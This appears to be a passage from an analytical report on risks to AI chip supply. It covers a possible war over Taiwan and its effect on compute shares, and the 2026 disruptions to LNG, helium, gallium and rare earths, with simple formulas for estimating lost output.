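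*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* discusses compute, but its author calls the discussion mostly speculation and asks for someone to model it. The post's main criticism is that AI forecasts usually leave out a Taiwan war, or include one only as a response to AI. At the time, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027, which the author thought was a little high, and a 37% chance before 2030. Bloomberg Economics considers the probability of war low for now, though rising.

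The author is unsure which country would come out ahead, but thinks the United States might keep much of its lead in compute because China also depends on Taiwanese chips. This is plausible for the existing stock of compute but less plausible for new production. If Nvidia's output fell from 23 million H100-equivalents a year to 2.3 million and Huawei still made 0.88 million, Huawei's output would rise from under 4% of Nvidia's to 38%.

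A blockade could also change who gets chips without reducing the total supply for long. For example, China might end the blockade in return for looser export controls or better access to TSMC. A forecast that correctly predicted the world's total compute could then still be wrong about how much each country has.

### Whether concentration deters an attack

Many people in Taiwan and the United States believe that the island's chip industry protects it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". The Stimson Center argues that the United States has a strong interest in defending the island because it needs Taiwanese AI chips. A war would also hurt China, which, according to Vision of Humanity, receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost China 11% of its GDP.

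Others think the same concentration could make an attack more likely. China might want to seize the factories, or to destroy them so that nobody else could use them.

The case against seizing TSMC's factories is strong. The company's former chairman, Mark Liu, said that they depend on a constant connection with foreign suppliers and that an attack would leave them unable to operate. Many engineers would probably leave as well. But these problems would not discourage a government that only wanted to deny chips to its rival, because it could do that by destroying the factories.

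In *TSMC Risk*, Thompson argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unbeatable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. He therefore wants Chinese companies to be able to buy Nvidia's chips and use TSMC, so that China would also lose access to them if it attacked. On this view, export controls on chips weaken that deterrent.

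China could also attack for reasons unrelated to chips. Bloomberg considers the most likely trigger for a war to be a belief in Beijing that Taiwan is about to declare independence. If such motives dominate, the probability of war hardly depends on where the world makes its chips.

Forecasters need to take a position on this when they compare futures with different shares. Suppose Taiwan makes 90% of AI chips and the chance of a war in a given year is 3%. The expected loss is 2.7% of that year's supply. If new factories abroad reduced the share to 60%, the result would depend on how the probability responded:

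| Effect of a lower share on the risk of war | Chance of war | Expected loss of supply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1.8% |
| China has less reason to attack | 2% | 1.2% |
| The silicon shield weakens | 5% | 3.0% |

In the last case, moving factories out of Taiwan would increase the expected loss. The chance of war would have to rise above 4.5%, and no evidence shows whether a change in Taiwan's share of chipmaking could raise it that much. The Stimson Center reports that American pressure to move chipmaking has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States, but trust is only loosely connected to the chance of an attack.

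Taiwan's share of advanced chip capacity will barely change in the next year or two, so a forecaster looking that far ahead can set the probability of war separately. In a forecast for 2032, when Varadarajan and colleagues expect Taiwan to have only 47% of logic capacity below 10 nm, Taiwan's share and the probability of war need to be consistent with each other.

Thompson's argument also implies that the probability of war depends on AI progress. If China became more likely to attack as America's lead in AI grew, war would be most likely in the years when a forecaster expected American compute to grow fastest. A simulation that drew war and compute growth independently would then underestimate how much compute a war was likely to remove.

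## Energy, gases and minerals that supplier shares leave out

Chip factories need electricity, gases and refined metals, which don't appear in the market shares of foundries or toolmakers. A shortage of any of these can affect several suppliers at once. Taiwan and South Korea both get 30 to 40% of their electricity from natural gas, and nearly all of that gas arrives by ship. A severe natural gas shortage could therefore cut TSMC's wafer and packaging output in the same month that it cuts production at the South Korean factories that make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

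Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. This disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of its helium supply. Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas.

### What Epoch AI expected

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written six weeks into the war, predicted that even a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't interrupt AI chip production. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70% by then. TSMC used 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, but at the average industrial price this cost only about $3 billion, or roughly 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI argued that chipmakers could pay far more for power and helium than most other buyers, and that Taiwan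 and South Korea would probably ration other industries first.

It described greater risks to data centres. It said that higher energy costs could stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia, that Iranian attacks could deter building in the Gulf states, and that those states might invest less in AI. These effects would change where and how quickly companies install chips, so a forecast of chip production alone would miss them. The United States, which has most of the large AI data centres, produces more gas than it uses, and its gas prices had barely moved.

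### What happened by November

The disruption lasted for months. An attack in March damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's LNG export plant, and in late September Qatar extended its suspension of some deliveries into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026). gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reported in November that European gas still cost more than twice as much as before the war.

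Qatar's helium comes from the same gas, so its helium exports fell too. Other producers then worsened the shortage by protecting their own supplies. St. John's *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026) reports that Russia restricted helium exports in April. China temporarily banned helium exports in July. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, announced that it would raise prices by an average of more than 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

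TSMC discussed helium and LNG supply risks in April, in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It said that it bought helium from several regions and had a safety stock, and that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG through at least May. The company expected gases and chemicals to cost more but saw no near-term threat to its operations. Three months later, the prepared remarks in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) didn't mention either.

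TSMC's results show no sign of a serious shortage:

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's forecast | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $39.0–40.2 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Third | $44.6–45.8 billion | $46.7 billion |

TSMC made both forecasts after the war had begun. Higher prices could explain the revenue growth, but TSMC also said it used more of its capacity in the second quarter than in the first. The earlier estimates put the growth in its 3 nm and 5 nm wafer output at 31% between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, or 19% if wafer prices rose by 10%. TSMC might have produced slightly more without the war, but a large loss of output is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

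There is less evidence about other companies. SK hynix said in March that there was "almost no chance" of the helium shortage affecting it, but that was only days into the war. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that one of the three helium suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, had restricted its deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any plant closures.

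Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, warned in June that helium was an overlooked bottleneck (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). The warning was reasonable, but Epoch AI's forecast was more accurate through November.

### A higher price and a missing input

Akimitsu gives a formula that explains why such a large rise in energy prices did so little damage. If making a product takes a quantity xᵢ of each input at a price pᵢ, its unit cost is C = Σ pᵢxᵢ, and input *i* makes up the share θᵢ = pᵢxᵢ ÷ C of that cost. When one price changes and the quantities stay the same,

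percentage change in C = θᵢ × percentage change in pᵢ.

TSMC spends 3% of its revenue on electricity. Its operating costs are about half of its revenue, so electricity is about 6% of those costs. Even if power prices had risen by the full 70% that gas did, TSMC's costs would have gone up by only about 4%. TSMC's wafers and packaging for an Nvidia B300 cost roughly $2,100, of which a little over $60 is for electricity. Doubling the price of power would add that amount again, which is about 0.15% of the chip's $43,000 selling price.

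A forecaster can also estimate how far an input's price could rise before production stopped making money. If operating profit is a share *m* of revenue and the input is a share *s*, the price can reach

1 + *m* ÷ *s*

times its old level before the profit is gone. TSMC's operating margin was 58% in early 2026, so the price of electricity could have risen about twentyfold, even if TSMC had charged its customers no more.

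The limit is much higher for a trace material. If TSMC spends 0.2% of its revenue on helium (an illustrative figure), the price of helium could rise almost 300-fold before it used up the company's profit. But Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon, which could replace helium, might cost 10,000 times as much. At that price, the neon for one wafer would cost 20 times what TSMC charges for the wafer, so neon isn't a practical substitute.

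The cost formula isn't useful when an input is unavailable. A factory that needs helium and has none can't make wafers, even if helium is a small share of its costs.

Between those two cases, a shortage is mainly a price problem for buyers who can outbid others. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappears, they can keep working normally by buying 36% of what remains. All other users would then have to cut their use by about 44%, which might mean less helium for balloons, medical scanners and research. AI chips should be among the last products to lose their helium, because they earn so much per wafer.

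### Which share of the helium mattered

Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium before the war, but Taiwan relied on Qatar for a much larger share of its supply. In 2025, Qatar provided nearly 88% of Taiwan's imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

The world share understates how much Taiwan's factories had to replace at short notice. But the 88% would have been a poor forecast of lost output, because Taiwan's buyers could switch to other suppliers. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by mid-July the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to all three.

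That solved the immediate problem but created a new dependence on American helium. The United States finished selling its federal helium system in 2024, so it no longer has a public reserve that might cover a domestic supply failure. In October 2026 the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers. New plants will take time, so if a second disruption hit American helium in 2027, it would probably be more dangerous than the loss of Qatar's supply was.

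### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, which gives the market a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 9,804, close to the maximum of 10,000. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. Gallium prices outside China rose sharply afterwards, according to Akimitsu.

The higher price hardly affects the cost of electronics. If gallium costs $1,000 a kilogram (an illustrative price), the tenth of a gram in a component costs ten cents, and a tenfold price rise would add 90 cents.

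Losing gallium altogether would do more harm, but it would be more likely to delay the equipment around an accelerator than to reduce the supply of advanced wafers. AI processors are made of silicon, while gallium compounds go into some power converters and into lasers for the optical links between servers. TSMC is closing an older factory that specialises in gallium nitride chips so that it can use the space to support advanced production. There is little public evidence that the export ban stopped any AI chip production.

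China suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and later extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force. The extension gives civilian buyers two more months to build up stocks, but its shortness shows how quickly the supply could end.

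Stockpiling gallium would be cheap. The world produced about 909 tonnes in 2025, worth $0.9 billion at the same illustrative price, which is less than two days of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But companies rarely disclose how much gallium they hold, so an outside forecaster can't tell how long their stockpiles would last.

New sources would take longer. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production if refiners added recovery equipment. Refiners have good reason to hesitate, because Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a new producer could be undercut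 in the same way once China lifted its restrictions. Recycling helps only a little because it mostly recovers factory scrap, and gallium has no good substitute.

A shortage of rare earths has already caused lost production, although of cars rather than chips. China does about 90% of the world's rare-earth processing, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week that May because it couldn't get enough rare-earth magnets. The magnets are a tiny part of a car's cost, so Ford could easily have paid a higher price if more had been available.

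Chip factories use rare earths in polishing powders, and their machines contain rare-earth magnets. A rare-earth cutoff would probably slow deliveries of new machines before it reduced output from the machines already running. The alternatives are poor, because recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets and magnets made without rare earths are about a tenth as strong. But manufacturers can often use less rare earth in each magnet. Akimitsu cites a US government estimate that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43%.

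### Deciding which inputs to model

A chip factory has hundreds of inputs, and a forecaster can't model them all. Four questions are enough to eliminate most of them:

1. **Share.** How much of the chipmaker's own supply could one event stop? The forecaster should include other producers that might restrict exports in response, as Russia and China did with helium.
2. **Stock.** How many weeks of normal use do the chipmaker and its suppliers have in storage?
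3. **Substitutes.** Could the chipmaker recycle the input, use less of it, switch to another material or outbid other industries for it?
4. **Time to restart.** How many weeks would pass before the old supplier recovered or another one took its place? If the factory itself had to stop, its own restart time counts too.

The answers give a rough estimate of the damage. If an event stops a fraction *L* of supply for *T* weeks, and the chipmaker has *W* weeks of normal use in storage, then

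weeks of output lost = *L* × *T* − *W*,

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose Taiwan had lost 88% of its helium for 12 weeks and had eight weeks in storage. It would have lost about 2.6 weeks of output. If its factories could also have recycled a fifth of the helium they used, they would have lost almost nothing. A loss of 30%, shared equally among all buyers, would have needed less than four weeks of stock.

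Multiplying the lost output by its probability then shows whether the input is worth including. A 5% chance of losing 2.6 weeks of output is an expected loss of 0.25% of a year's production. That is far less than the uncertainty about memory prices or packaging yield, and about a tenth of the 2.7% expected loss in the earlier example of a war over Taiwan. An input with such a small expected loss can stay out of the central forecast, but it may still belong in a scenario if the same event would hit several suppliers.

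| Input | Share at risk | Stock | Substitutes or other sources | Time to restart | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNG for Taiwan and South Korea | About 20% of world supply in 2026 | A week or two in Taiwan | Other exporters, coal | Qatar was at half its normal rate after eight months | A scenario that cuts logic, packaging and memory together |
| Helium | 30% of world supply, 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports | Probably weeks to a few months | American supply, recycling, outbidding other users | Depends on gas production | A scenario in which American supply also fails |
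| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Unknown | Recovery at alumina refineries | Probably years | A possible delay to power and optical parts |
| Rare earths | 90% of processing | Unknown | Using less in each magnet | Years | A possible delay to new chipmaking machines |

LNG deserves the most attention because Taiwan can store so little of it and because no chipmaker can avoid a general blackout by spending more. But a blockade of Taiwan would stop both gas deliveries and chip exports, so if a scenario already removes all of the island's output, subtracting more for the loss of power would count the same loss twice.
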